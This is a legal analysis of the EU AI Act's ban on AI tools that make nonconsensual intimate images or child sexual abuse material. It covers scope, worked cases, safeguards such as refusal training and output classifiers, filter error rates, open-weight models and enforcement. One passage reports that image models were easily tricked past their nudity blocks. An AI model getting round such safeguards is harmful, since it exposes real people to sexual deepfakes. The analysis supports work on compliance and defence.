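National authorities would have more freedom. The Court decided in Expedia (2012), another competition case, that a Commission notice did not bind them. Two authorities could therefore read the same guidelines and disagree about whether a string bikini counts as exposing the buttocks. A company could challenge an authority's decision in a national court, which could refer the question to the Court of Justice. Such references typically take more than a year, so an authoritative answer is unlikely before 2028.

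## Which images does the ban cover, and which does it leave out?

Until a court rules, a company that wants to know whether a picture falls under the ban has to work it out from Article 5(1)(ba), Article 5(1b) and recital 12. Read together, they lead to five questions:

1. Can someone identify the person in the picture?
2. Does the picture look realistic?
3. Does it show the person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity?
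4. Did the person explicitly consent to this picture?
5. If the tool edited a picture that was already intimate, did the edit expose more or change the sexual activity?

These questions determine which material is forbidden, but whether a company breaks the law by offering a tool that makes such material also depends on the tool's purpose and safeguards.

### Who is identifiable?

The AI Act does not define an "identifiable natural person". A court would probably use the definition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, since recital 12 refers to the GDPR on consent. Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if someone can work out who they are, directly or indirectly, for instance from a name or a physical feature.

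On that reading, the picture doesn't have to show a face. If a tool undresses a woman in a photo cropped at the neck, her friends may still recognise her from a distinctive tattoo or her own living room in the background. A caption with her name could also identify her.

The ban also covers images made without a source photo, because it applies to generating material as well as manipulating it. If a chatbot refuses to draw a famous actress naked, a user might leave out her name and describe her features until the result looks just like her. If people recognise her, she is identifiable. A woman who happens to resemble a randomly generated face would have a much weaker case, since neither the user nor the company could have known that she exists.

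The ban does not cover pictures of invented people, however explicit. Mantzarlis and Shultz tested undressing websites with a picture of a woman who did not exist, so the nude images they got back fell outside the ban.

The law doesn't mention dead people. The GDPR doesn't protect them, and if courts interpret the ban the same way, it would not cover a fake nude of a film star who died in the 1960s. Her family would have to rely on national law.

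### What is realistic?

Recital 12 kept the Council's test for realism. The person has to look or sound credible, but the setting can be absurd. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies don't count as realistic.

Whether the ban covers a picture does not depend on whether anyone believes it is real. In *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, an article for a Japanese nonprofit, Yokota (2026) makes the related point that labelling a picture as fictional does not settle whether the ban applies. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban just by labelling every nude "AI-generated".

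The ban does not cover a manga drawing of a naked classmate, even if the whole school can tell who it is. This is a gap, because recognisable drawings can humiliate people too. The ban probably leaves out drawings because they have a long history as satire and art, and because few viewers take them as evidence of what someone did or looks like undressed.

Companies could abuse the exclusion for impossible bodies. A company might offer photorealistic nudes of real women with small pointed ears and argue that no human body looks like that. A regulator would answer that the women's faces and breasts are credible and that the ears are decoration. The regulator should win, since otherwise any company could escape the ban with a trivial addition. However, recital 12 doesn't specify how impossible a body has to be to be excluded.

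Recital 12 also mentions art, but it exempts only "non-realistic artistic nude works". The realism requirement already excludes those, so artists get no extra protection. If a satirist uses AI to make a photorealistic nude of a head of government and hangs it in a gallery, the picture meets every condition of the ban unless the head of government has consented. The satirist could still ask a court to weigh freedom of expression, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

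### What is sexually explicit activity?

Recital 12 lists the intimate parts, but neither it nor the article defines "sexually explicit activities". Intercourse, oral sex and masturbation obviously qualify. The person doesn't have to be naked, because recital 12 excludes partly nude pictures only if they show no sexually explicit activity. The ban therefore covers a fake picture of a woman having sex in a long dress.

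This part of the rule also extends the ban to sound. An audio recording can't show a body part, but a tool could clone a colleague's voice and produce fake audio of her having sex. A written sex scene about her is probably not covered by the ban, since text is not much like the "images, videos, audio or similar material" in the article.

Sexual poses are harder to classify. Some Grok users asked for them, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted the resulting images as sexualised. But the article requires the person to be "engaged in" an activity, and a woman who bends over in a swimsuit is only posing. A picture that shows nothing more would probably fall outside the ban.

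A regulator would have a better case against a picture of a dressed woman with semen on her face. But unlike American law and recent British legislation, the EU ban doesn't mention sexual fluids, so the regulator would have to argue that the picture shows a sexual act that has just ended. A court could accept that, but a provider could reasonably reply that EU lawmakers could have copied the American or British wording if they had wanted to include such pictures.

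### What did the person agree to?

The consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must be for "that generation or manipulation". The first four conditions come from the GDPR's general definition of consent. The GDPR adds "explicit" for sensitive information, such as data about someone's health or sex life.

Each condition excludes something different:

- A model who agrees because her agency threatens to drop her has not consented freely.
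- If she agrees to one topless picture, her consent is not specific enough to cover a sex video.
- She is not informed if the agency tells her that the tool will only change her clothes.
- Her silence is neither unambiguous nor explicit, even if she knows about the picture and doesn't object.

Yokota points out that making a photo public is not consent to someone turning it into a sexual image. The same applies to people who sell nude pictures of themselves. An AI tool that makes a nude image of an adult performer without her consent produces forbidden material, even if she already has thousands of nudes online.

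Only the person in the picture can give this consent. A man who uploads a photo of himself with his former girlfriend can agree to an explicit picture of himself, but not of her.

The ban does not limit how explicit an image of an adult may be if that adult has given valid consent. A performer can use AI to make sexual videos of herself, and a couple can make them together.

### When does editing an intimate picture count?

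Article 5(1b) exempts edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity in a picture. The wording is clumsy because it literally says that an AI system "shall not constitute manipulation", and a system cannot be a manipulation. Recital 12 makes the meaning clear with examples of exempt edits: changing the background, adding a text heading, or improving the contrast or brightness.

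Removing the black bar from a censored nude or the underwear from a topless photo increases exposure. Turning a nude photo into a video of the same person having sex adds sexual activity. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that many undressing websites sell this kind of video, with a menu of sex acts and poses.

The exemption covers some edits that make a leaked photo far more harmful. Suppose someone leaks a woman's private nude photo, and a stranger uses an AI tool to move her from her bedroom to her employer's lobby and add a heading with her full name. Both edits are among the examples of exempt changes in recital 12, so the ban doesn't cover them. Yokota notes that Article 5(1b) gives no general permission under other laws. The stranger may well be committing a crime by posting the picture.

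The exemption in Article 5(1b) still makes sense, because the AI Act targets tools that create intimate pictures, and adjusting a photo's brightness creates nothing intimate. Without the exemption, the maker of an ordinary AI photo editor might have to check for consent before letting users brighten a nude.

It is unclear whether the ban covers face swaps. If a tool puts a colleague's face on an existing photo of a naked porn performer, the body is as exposed as before, so the provider could argue that Article 5(1b) exempts the edit. If that argument were right, the ban would not cover one of the oldest kinds of sexual deepfake.

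But Article 5(1b) limits only the word "manipulation", and the tool has also generated something new, a nude picture of the colleague. Recital 14 describes the ban as limited to cases where someone uses AI to increase "the level of nudity or explicitness". For the colleague, that level has gone from none to full nudity. A court would very probably reject the provider's argument. The performer's claim would be weaker, since the edit exposes no more of her body than the original photo.

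### Ten worked cases

The table assumes that each picture is realistic and shows an identifiable adult who has not consented, except where it states otherwise.

| Picture | Does the ban cover it? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Full frontal nude made from a clothed photo | Yes | It shows the genitals |
| Woman naked to the waist | Yes | Exposed female breasts are on the list |
| Man naked to the waist | No | The list names only female breasts, nipples and areolae |
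| Clothed woman put into an ordinary bikini | No | No intimate part is visible |
| Woman in transparent underwear | Probably | Intimate parts are visible through the fabric |
| Cartoon nude of a recognisable person | No | It is not realistic |
| Photorealistic nude of an invented person | No | Nobody is identifiable |
| Virtual try-on of opaque lingerie | No | The lingerie covers the intimate parts |
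| Simulated mammogram of a particular patient | Only without her explicit consent | Recital 12 allows medical uses with consent |
| Brightened copy of an existing nude | No | The edit exposes nothing more |

A regulator can more easily apply the ban to an image of someone in transparent briefs than to one of someone in a transparent bra. A provider can argue that a breast under sheer fabric is not "exposed", but recital 12 doesn't apply that word to the genitals, pubic area or anus. The provider could still argue that the fabric means they are not "revealed", but that would be an odd description of something plainly visible.

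But if the try-on lingerie is sheer lace and the customer's nipples show through, the shop should get her explicit consent first. The person who uploads the photo may not be the person in it, so a shop that trusts the uploader could show a stranger's breasts.

Recital 12 mentions mammograms, probably to reassure hospitals, although nobody would mistake an X-ray of the breast for a nude photo. Most medical uses would not need the consent rule. Artificial mammograms generated to train radiologists show no identifiable patient, and software that sharpens a real scan doesn't expose more of the patient's body. Consent matters when a tool creates a new image of a particular woman, such as a realistic picture of how her chest would look after reconstructive surgery.

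### The bikini gap

Grok became notorious over requests to put women in bikinis. Suppose a stranger makes such a request with a photo of an identifiable woman in office clothes, without her consent, and gets a realistic picture of her standing in an ordinary bikini. The bikini covers her breasts, genitals and pubic area, so the picture shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. Recital 12 confirms that the ban doesn't affect partly nude pictures of this kind.

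Seck and Maier (2026), of the digital rights organisation Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, pointed out the gap on 31 March in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. They wrote that the drafts would not necessarily cover many of the images Grok had made on X, such as those of women in bikinis, even though these could do great harm. The gap is deliberate, since their article appeared more than five weeks before the negotiators reached a deal and the Council's draft had already expressly excluded such pictures.

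The ban does not necessarily cover a picture of a woman in a bikini, but it could if the tool makes the bikini wet and see-through, or so small that it leaves the buttocks bare. It could also cover a picture of a woman in a bikini having sex.

One argument for covering ordinary bikini pictures is that a stranger has partly undressed the woman in front of her colleagues, probably for much the same reason that others make nudes. This violates her dignity, personal autonomy and private life, on which recital 11 bases the ban, whether or not her nipples are visible. The edit also increases the level of nudity, which is how recital 14 describes the conduct that the ban targets.

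Lawmakers could have banned tools that edit a picture of a clothed person to show them in swimwear or underwear without their consent. A filter would then compare the picture before and after the edit. Anyone could still change the lighting in a holiday photo of a woman who was already wearing a bikini.

The main difficulty is that the same edit is often harmless. A swimwear shop's try-on tool takes a photo of a customer in ordinary clothes and returns a picture of her in a bikini, the same kind of edit Grok made. The difference is that the customer wanted the picture, which a filter can't determine from the image alone. Under a wider rule that covered bikini images, the shop would need each customer's explicit consent before generating a picture of her in a swimsuit. Such a rule would require many more consent checks, which Seck and Maier warn can create privacy risks of their own, particularly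 for vulnerable groups such as sex workers.

A wider rule would also restrict political speech. Suppose a campaigner criticises a prime minister's climate policy with a realistic picture of him in swimming trunks, up to his waist in floodwater. The prime minister is unlikely to give explicit consent, and the picture shows nothing that most people consider intimate. According to Recital 14, the ban interferes with freedom of expression but is justified because it is "closely tailored". That would be much harder to argue if the ban, which carries the highest fines in the AI Act, also covered pictures like this one.

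Some campaigners think the adopted ban is already too broad. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, calls the ban's concepts of intimacy and sexual content "problematic and potentially overbroad". The groups expect companies to filter too much, harming sex workers and restricting consensual adult expression and information about sexual and reproductive health. For example, a clinic might use an AI picture of an invented woman to show how to check a breast for lumps. The ban doesn't cover that picture, but a strict filter may block it anyway.

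EDRi also objects that the ban emphasises body parts and identifiability when the real issue for adult victims is consent. This fairly describes what victims suffer, but it is hard to reconcile with the worry that the ban is too broad. If lack of consent were enough, the ban would also cover bikini pictures and many other edits, and companies would have to filter more.

Seck and Maier want providers to stop the forbidden pictures without blocking the lawful ones, and they ask lawmakers to be realistic about what lawful users will lose. They conclude that the law can only do a limited amount to prevent bikini pictures, and that society also has to discourage people from making them.

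The EU could have met some of the objections with a narrower rule that covered only edits putting people in swimwear or underwear, and exempted satire and try-on tools. But Grok was a general chatbot, and its users could have described almost any request as a joke or a try-on. A rule that stopped the bikini requests on X would have required the chatbot to find out who was in each photo and whether she wanted the edit. Leaving out ordinary bikinis was defensible for that reason, though the ban doesn't cover most of the pictures that led to it.

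A woman shown in a fake bikini picture can still use the remedies that national laws offer for violations of a person's image, privacy or dignity, which Recital 16 preserves. She can also complain to a data protection authority, but neither route stops a company from offering the tool.

X's rules from January were stricter than the ban on this point. X could allow ordinary bikini edits again without violating Article 5, although it would probably have to justify the decision under the DSA.

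### Sexual depictions of children

Article 5(1)(bb) separately bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. It refers to the definitions in Directive 2011/93/EU, the law on the sexual abuse of children, rather than the list in recital 12.

The directive treats everyone under 18 as a child. Its definition includes depictions of a child in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct, and depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. It extends to people who merely appear to be children and to realistic images of children. Point (bb) also covers live performances of this kind, as the directive defines them.

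The ban on child sexual abuse material is stricter than the one on adult material. The child doesn't have to be identifiable or even exist, and recital 11 expressly mentions wholly synthetic material. Consent makes no difference. The exemption in Article 5(1b) applies only to the adult ban in point (ba), so someone who uses an AI tool to brighten an existing abuse picture can't rely on it.

One exception applies where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had legal authority to do what would otherwise be a crime. According to recital 13, the exception includes police work and tests of whether an AI system complies with the ban. Point (ba) has no such exception, so anyone who tests whether a tool can produce nude images of adults needs volunteers who explicitly agree, or pictures of invented people.

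The two bans overlap for real children, because an identifiable 15-year-old is also a "natural person" under point (ba). This matters if a tool alters her school photo to show her topless. The picture shows no sexual conduct, and a provider could argue that breasts are not "sexual organs" under the older definition, so point (bb) might not cover it. Point (ba) would, because recital 12 lists exposed female breasts.

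Point (ba) sets no minimum age for consent, so a provider might claim that the girl agreed. A regulator would have good reason to reject that claim, because the legal requirements for consent are strict and children are easy to pressure.

Neither ban clearly covers the bikini pictures of teenage girls that Bouchaud documented in January, because an ordinary bikini hides the sexual organs and every part on the list. If the girl is in a sexual pose, a regulator could argue that the picture shows sexually explicit conduct, and some courts might agree. If she is just standing on a beach, the picture probably falls outside both bans, even if a man made it for sexual reasons and the girl had asked Grok only to turn her into a ballerina.

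## What must companies do to comply, and who enforces the ban?

An image tool can be lawful even if it produces a forbidden picture. Article 5, paragraph 1a of the signed regulation sets separate conditions for companies that offer image tools and for those who use them. The same conditions apply to the adult ban and the ban on child sexual abuse material. Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Tech Policy Press in June that "this is not a strict prohibition", because it depends on a system's purpose and how people use it.

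### When offering a tool breaks the law

A provider breaks the law if making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. Under the AI Act, the intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider that advertises "undress anyone" on its homepage therefore breaks the law. Safeguards such as filters do not make a system with a forbidden purpose legal.

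A more careful website might advertise nudes "for consenting adults only". A regulator could argue that the rest of the site shows a different purpose, for example if it invites users to upload pictures of their classmates. The regulator could also accept the claim and rely on the other test.

Under that test, a provider breaks the law if the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The outcome can be foreseeable from the system's design, training or features. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* lists face-swapping apps among the general-purpose software that people use for sexual deepfakes. If such an app offers nude bodies in its menu, its maker can easily foresee that users will make sexual deepfakes with them. After the Grok scandal, hardly any company that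 lets people edit photos of others could claim that it didn't foresee this misuse.

"Reproducible" excludes one-off results. If a tester makes 100 ordinary requests and gets 30 nude pictures of a real person, the outcome is clearly reproducible. A single such picture in a million edits probably isn't reproducible, unless the same request produces it again.

Under Recital 12, providers of tools meant to produce intimate pictures should also have a reliable way to collect consent and demonstrate it later. This requirement is badly drafted, because it refers to systems intended for material "falling under this prohibition", and no consent procedure could make a system intended for non-consensual pictures lawful. The requirement makes sense only for services whose customers, such as adult performers, want nudes of themselves. Such a service might compare each uploaded photo with a live selfie.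 It would then hold face scans alongside nude pictures, which would be a serious privacy risk if anyone broke into its servers.

Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, told Tech Policy Press that whoever creates or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they didn't give it. The recital partly does this, because a service without consent records would have little evidence to show a regulator.

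### The safeguards and the list of body parts

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards but doesn't require every company to use all of them. The last column below is an analysis of how a company could apply the list of body parts to each safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it does | How the list comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removes pictures before the model learns from them | Labels for the pictures to remove |
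| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline certain requests | Choice of example requests |
| Safe prompt design and prompt guardrails | Give the model fixed instructions and check each request | Wording of the rules |
| Output controls, classification and filtering | Check a picture before the user sees it | Labels for the classifier |
| Usage restrictions | Limit who can use a feature and for what | Choice of features that need proof of consent |
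| Abuse detection | Finds accounts that keep asking for forbidden pictures | Definition of a violation |
| Notice and action | Lets people report a picture and has the company respond | Instructions for the staff who review reports |

The list of intimate parts matters most for data cleaning and output classifiers, because both depend on people labelling pictures. For data cleaning, labellers mark every training picture that shows genitals, exposed buttocks or another listed part, and the company removes those pictures. A model trained on little nudity will usually draw naked bodies badly.

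The ban concerns pictures made without consent, but data cleaning also removes medical photos, paintings and pictures of willing models. A company that wants its generator to illustrate an anatomy textbook may prefer to keep these images and rely on later checks.

An output classifier is a second model that checks each finished picture. It typically scores the picture for each label, such as 0.93 for "exposed female breast", and the company blocks any picture that scores above a chosen threshold. A company that built its classifier around a nipple rule like Meta's would have to relabel its training pictures, because recital 12 also covers exposed buttocks and bare breasts with the nipple hidden. Its labellers would also have to decide whether a breast under a sheer blouse is "exposed", which the law leaves unclear.

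Even a perfect nudity classifier could not apply the ban on its own, because it could not determine whether the person exists or has agreed to the picture. It would also have to compare the original photo with the result, since brightening an existing nude is exempt. The simplest solution for a general chatbot is to block all realistic nudity when users edit photos of people, although this also stops some lawful requests.

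Köver writes that OpenAI and Google already block requests to show a person naked or having sex, but that users can get around the blocks. The explainer links to an October 2026 report by the technology site Ars Technica, in which researchers said new models from both companies were easily tricked into making nudes.

### What a filter's errors mean at scale

A hypothetical photo editor handles 1,000,000 edits a day, 5,000 of which are requests for forbidden pictures. Its filter catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it stops 4,900 forbidden pictures and lets 100 through. It also blocks 9,950 of the 995,000 lawful edits, so about two out of three blocked edits are lawful.

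The filter is right in 99.0% of cases. A filter that blocked nothing would be right in 99.5% of cases, because only 0.5% of requests are forbidden. A company's claim that its filter is "99% accurate" is therefore almost meaningless. A regulator needs separate figures for how many forbidden pictures the filter misses and how many lawful ones it blocks.

The company could lower the threshold so that the filter blocks more. If the filter then catches 99.5% of the forbidden pictures but wrongly flags 3% of the rest, only 25 forbidden pictures get through each day, but 29,850 lawful edits are blocked. For each additional forbidden picture it stops, the filter blocks about 265 more lawful edits.

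A filter that blocks some harmless pictures may still be worthwhile. A customer whose holiday photo is blocked is annoyed but can use other software, while a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her cannot undo that. But a breast cancer charity would weigh these harms differently if the filter kept blocking its pictures.

The company could also send the 14,850 flagged edits through a slower, more careful check. If this check cleared 80% of the false alarms, the number of blocked lawful edits would fall from 9,950 to 1,990. But if it also cleared 2% of the forbidden pictures, the number getting through would rise from 100 to 198.

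An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 forbidden requests target people with lighter skin and 1,000 target people with darker skin, and the filter catches 99% of the first group but only 94% of the second. The overall rate is still 98%, but 60 of the 100 pictures that get through show people with darker skin, who make up only a fifth of the targets. This can happen if the classifier was trained mostly on pictures of light-skinned bodies.

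False alarms can be just as uneven. If half of the lawful edits show women and the filter wrongly flags 1.5% of those but only 0.5% of the rest, it blocks about 7,460 lawful edits of women and 2,490 of everyone else. Some difference is likely under recital 12, because a filter has to detect exposed breasts on women but doesn't need to flag a man's bare chest. The company should therefore measure its errors by sex and skin tone as well as overall.

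Error rates also depend on the test pictures. A classifier can score almost perfectly on a test that mixes pornography with photos of people in winter coats, but do much worse on sheer blouses and string bikinis. Measurements from 2025 could not have used recital 12's list, because negotiators only agreed on it in May 2026. A company that relies on older figures needs to retest its filter with the new labels.

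### What is "reasonable and adequate"?

Under recital 12, safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material, taking foreseeable misuse into account. The law sets no minimum percentage of forbidden material that safeguards must catch.

The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital also accepts a sufficient reduction. The maker of the invented photo editor would cite the recital and point out that the editor's filter stops 98% of forbidden pictures. A regulator would cite the article and reply that the filter still lets through 100 pictures a day, or 36,500 a year, each showing a real person.

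The company probably has the stronger case if no competitor's filter works much better, since no filter is perfect and the negotiators evidently knew that. Its case would be far weaker if a rival's filter missed only ten pictures a day at a similar cost. The state of the art also improves, so a filter that is adequate in December 2026 may not be adequate a year later.

Recital 12 requires companies both to match the state of the art and to effectively reduce the number of forbidden pictures. If every company's filter were easy to trick, they could all match the state of the art without doing much to reduce that number. This matters for general chatbots, given the October report that Köver cites.

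Tech Policy Press reported that in June Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women. The article did not report how many showed intimate parts, so some may fall outside the ban.

A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. Suppose a woman shows a company the prompt that someone used to undress her in an image with its tool. If the company does nothing and the same prompt still works a month later, it may be in breach even if its filter is otherwise good. For providers that keep control of their system by offering it through a website or platform, recital 12 suggests ways to report and follow up such cases, within the limits of privacy law.

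The regulator probably bears the burden of proof, but the word "demonstrably" suggests that the company should be able to produce evidence too. A sensible company would keep dated test results and a record of how it handled each complaint.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. Köver gives the image generator Stable Diffusion as an example. The developer can clean the training data before release, but afterwards it can't check the pictures people make, suspend accounts or take the copies back.

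Recital 12 requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. The operator of a chatbot can improve its filter the day after a complaint. An open-weight developer can fix the next version and warn people about the old one, but the old copies will still work.

The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not systems that fall under Article 5, so a developer can't avoid the ban by giving its system away. It might argue that it published only a model, whereas the ban covers AI systems. The Act does distinguish between the two, and a model generally needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. It is unclear how far this argument would protect a developer whose model needed only free, widely available software to run. A company that built an undressing app on the model would be the app's provider and could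 not use the argument.

AlgorithmWatch opposed holding open-source developers liable for every misuse. One reason, Köver reports, was that it feared this would cripple free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. Köver writes that the new rules take this concern into account, because anyone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards creates a new system and is responsible for it.

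Article 5 has no sentence to that effect, but its wording supports a similar result. An outcome counts against the original provider only if people can get it without "significant technical modification". Retraining a model on pornography would be a significant modification, but changing an ordinary setting surely wouldn't. The disputes will be about cases in between. If almost anyone could switch off a safeguard, its developer would struggle to argue that doing so was a significant modification.

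*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on deepfakes of women in the European Parliament, calls for the EU's rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models. The rules are hardest to enforce when a person runs an altered model at home, because there may be no company for a regulator to pursue.

### Does the ban apply to private users?

Two public statements overstate how the ban applies to private users. Tech Policy Press reported that the law would bar users from intentionally creating such images, and the European Commission announced on 2 December that nobody may use such systems in the EU.

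Article 5 bans "the use" of these systems, but paragraph 1a limits this to deployers who use a system for the purpose of making forbidden material. Personal, non-professional users don't count as deployers, so a man who uses AI to undress a neighbour in a photo out of spite is outside the ban, although he may be committing a crime under national law.

If he starts charging €5 a picture in a chat group, his activity becomes professional and the ban applies to him. The law is less clear if he posts the pictures free for thousands of strangers. In Lindqvist (2003), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing people's details on a website open to everyone was not a purely personal activity. A regulator could apply the same reasoning here. The man would answer that the AI Act's exclusion also uses the word "non-professional", and that he earns nothing.

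The law is also unclear about whether someone who builds an undressing tool for their own use is a provider. The definition has no exclusion for private activity, and a provider can put a system into service for its own use. A literal reading might therefore cover a hobbyist who retrains an open-weight model at home. But a provider must also act under its own name or trademark, which hardly describes someone working alone for private use, so a court might well reject that reading.

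Whether a business or other deployer breaks the law depends on its purpose. A design studio may use a poorly protected image generator for lawful work, and getting a nude picture by accident is not a violation. But a studio that bypasses a good filter to digitally undress an actress breaks the law, even if the tool's provider fully complied with it.

The ban still applies to an undressing website even if every customer is a private person, because the tests for providers don't depend on whether customers are deployers.

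### Who supervises which company

The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities have enforced the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The adopted amendments divide responsibility for the ban between them.

| Who may have broken the ban | Who supervises them |
|---|---|
| A company whose chatbot runs on its own general-purpose model | AI Office |
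| A company whose image tool is part of a very large online platform | AI Office |
| An undressing website that uses another company's model | National authorities |
| An advertising agency that uses a chatbot to undress a celebrity | National authorities |

xAI falls under the AI Office for Grok on both grounds, because it develops the chatbot as well as the model, and one version of Grok is part of X. Köver describes enforcement of the ban as a national task that the AI Office coordinates. That is right for most undressing websites but not for the largest chatbots.

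If a national authority suspects that a system under the AI Office's supervision breaks the ban, it can ask the office to investigate. The office has up to four months to say whether it will act. People can also use an online form to complain directly to the office about systems it supervises, or they can go to court.

The AI Office can order a company to explain its system and give officials access to it. It can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and bring in outside experts. It could then measure a filter's errors itself instead of relying on the company's figures. The company can offer commitments, such as improving its filter, and the office can make them binding and close the case.

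Before the AI Office decides that a company has broken the law, it must send the company its preliminary findings. It can then order changes and impose a fine. If the company ignores the order, the office can add a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is up to about €1.4 million a day.

The Commission has been investigating X under the DSA since January and has presumably collected many documents about Grok. But under recital 32, authorities can use information from a DSA case to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, so the AI Office might have to request the same documents again. It also can't fine xAI under this ban for pictures that Grok made in January, because the ban did not yet apply.

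### Fines for large and small companies

Fines are capped at either €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the cap is whichever amount is higher for most companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. These enterprises generally have fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in turnover. Small mid-caps, the next size up, get the lower cap for some other violations of the AI Act but not for this one.

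A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of €700 million, and a small mid-cap with €100 million could face €35 million. An undressing website with €4 million in turnover would face at most €280,000.

The lower limit is odd for a ban aimed partly at small undressing services. It protects ordinary start-ups from ruin over a mistake, but it also protects companies whose whole business is illegal. If the website keeps a quarter of its turnover as profit, it earns €1 million a year and could pay the largest possible fine with less than four months' profit.

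For such a website, an order to stop operating in the EU matters more than a fine. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the product safety law from which the AI Act takes many of its enforcement powers, also lets authorities order restrictions on access to a website if they have no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk. The operator can move the site to a new address, so authorities may have to restrict access again.

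### Countries without an enforcer

In June 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had designated an authority to supervise AI systems, Tech Policy Press reported. The AI Act's deadline was August 2025. Even the designated authorities often lacked powers because their national parliaments had not yet passed the necessary laws. Berdaï named Italy and Denmark as two of the few countries that had passed them.

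Luxembourg could not yet enforce the AI Act at all, according to Berdaï, although its data protection authority could act under the GDPR when a tool processed personal data. Lithuania's communications regulator said it was still unclear how national authorities and the AI Office would divide the work.

Some countries have since caught up. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur took on the role in the summer and received more than 40 new posts for its AI tasks, according to Köver. The staff in those posts also have to supervise many other kinds of AI.

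The gaps matter mostly for undressing websites, because the AI Office handles the large chatbots itself. If a country has no working authority, the office can't simply take over a case against a website that uses someone else's model. An authority in another country can act, but generally only for its own market.

Many of these websites also have no office in the EU to inspect. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based offshore. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate, told Tech Policy Press that requiring an identifiable victim creates a much higher threshold for enforcement at the product level.

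### App stores, search engines and Meta

An app store that lists another company's app normally does nothing that Article 5 bans, because the app's provider, not the store, places the app on the market. The Commission is therefore using the DSA to pressure the companies that help users find these tools.

On 2 December the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Such a request is an early step and doesn't mean the Commission has found a violation.

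American officials had already sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 nudification apps in their stores, Tate (2026) reported in July in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*.

Shultz and colleagues want the EU to go further and require app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they do business with. They also want rules for gateway sites, which publish a page about a real person with a link to an undressing tool. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 of the names on gateway sites. The ban probably doesn't cover a gateway site that only links to someone else's tool, even though its page names a person for visitors to undress.

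The proposal to involve payment companies and web hosts makes sense because they are easier to reach than the undressing websites. A website can quickly change its name, but it still needs someone to process its customers' payments. However, an overcautious payment company might also drop lawful adult businesses, which have little power to object.

### The first days of the ban

No authority appears to have announced a fine or an order under the ban in its first three days. This is unsurprising, since even an urgent case requires evidence and a chance for the company to respond. Most of the popular undressing websites were still online in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).
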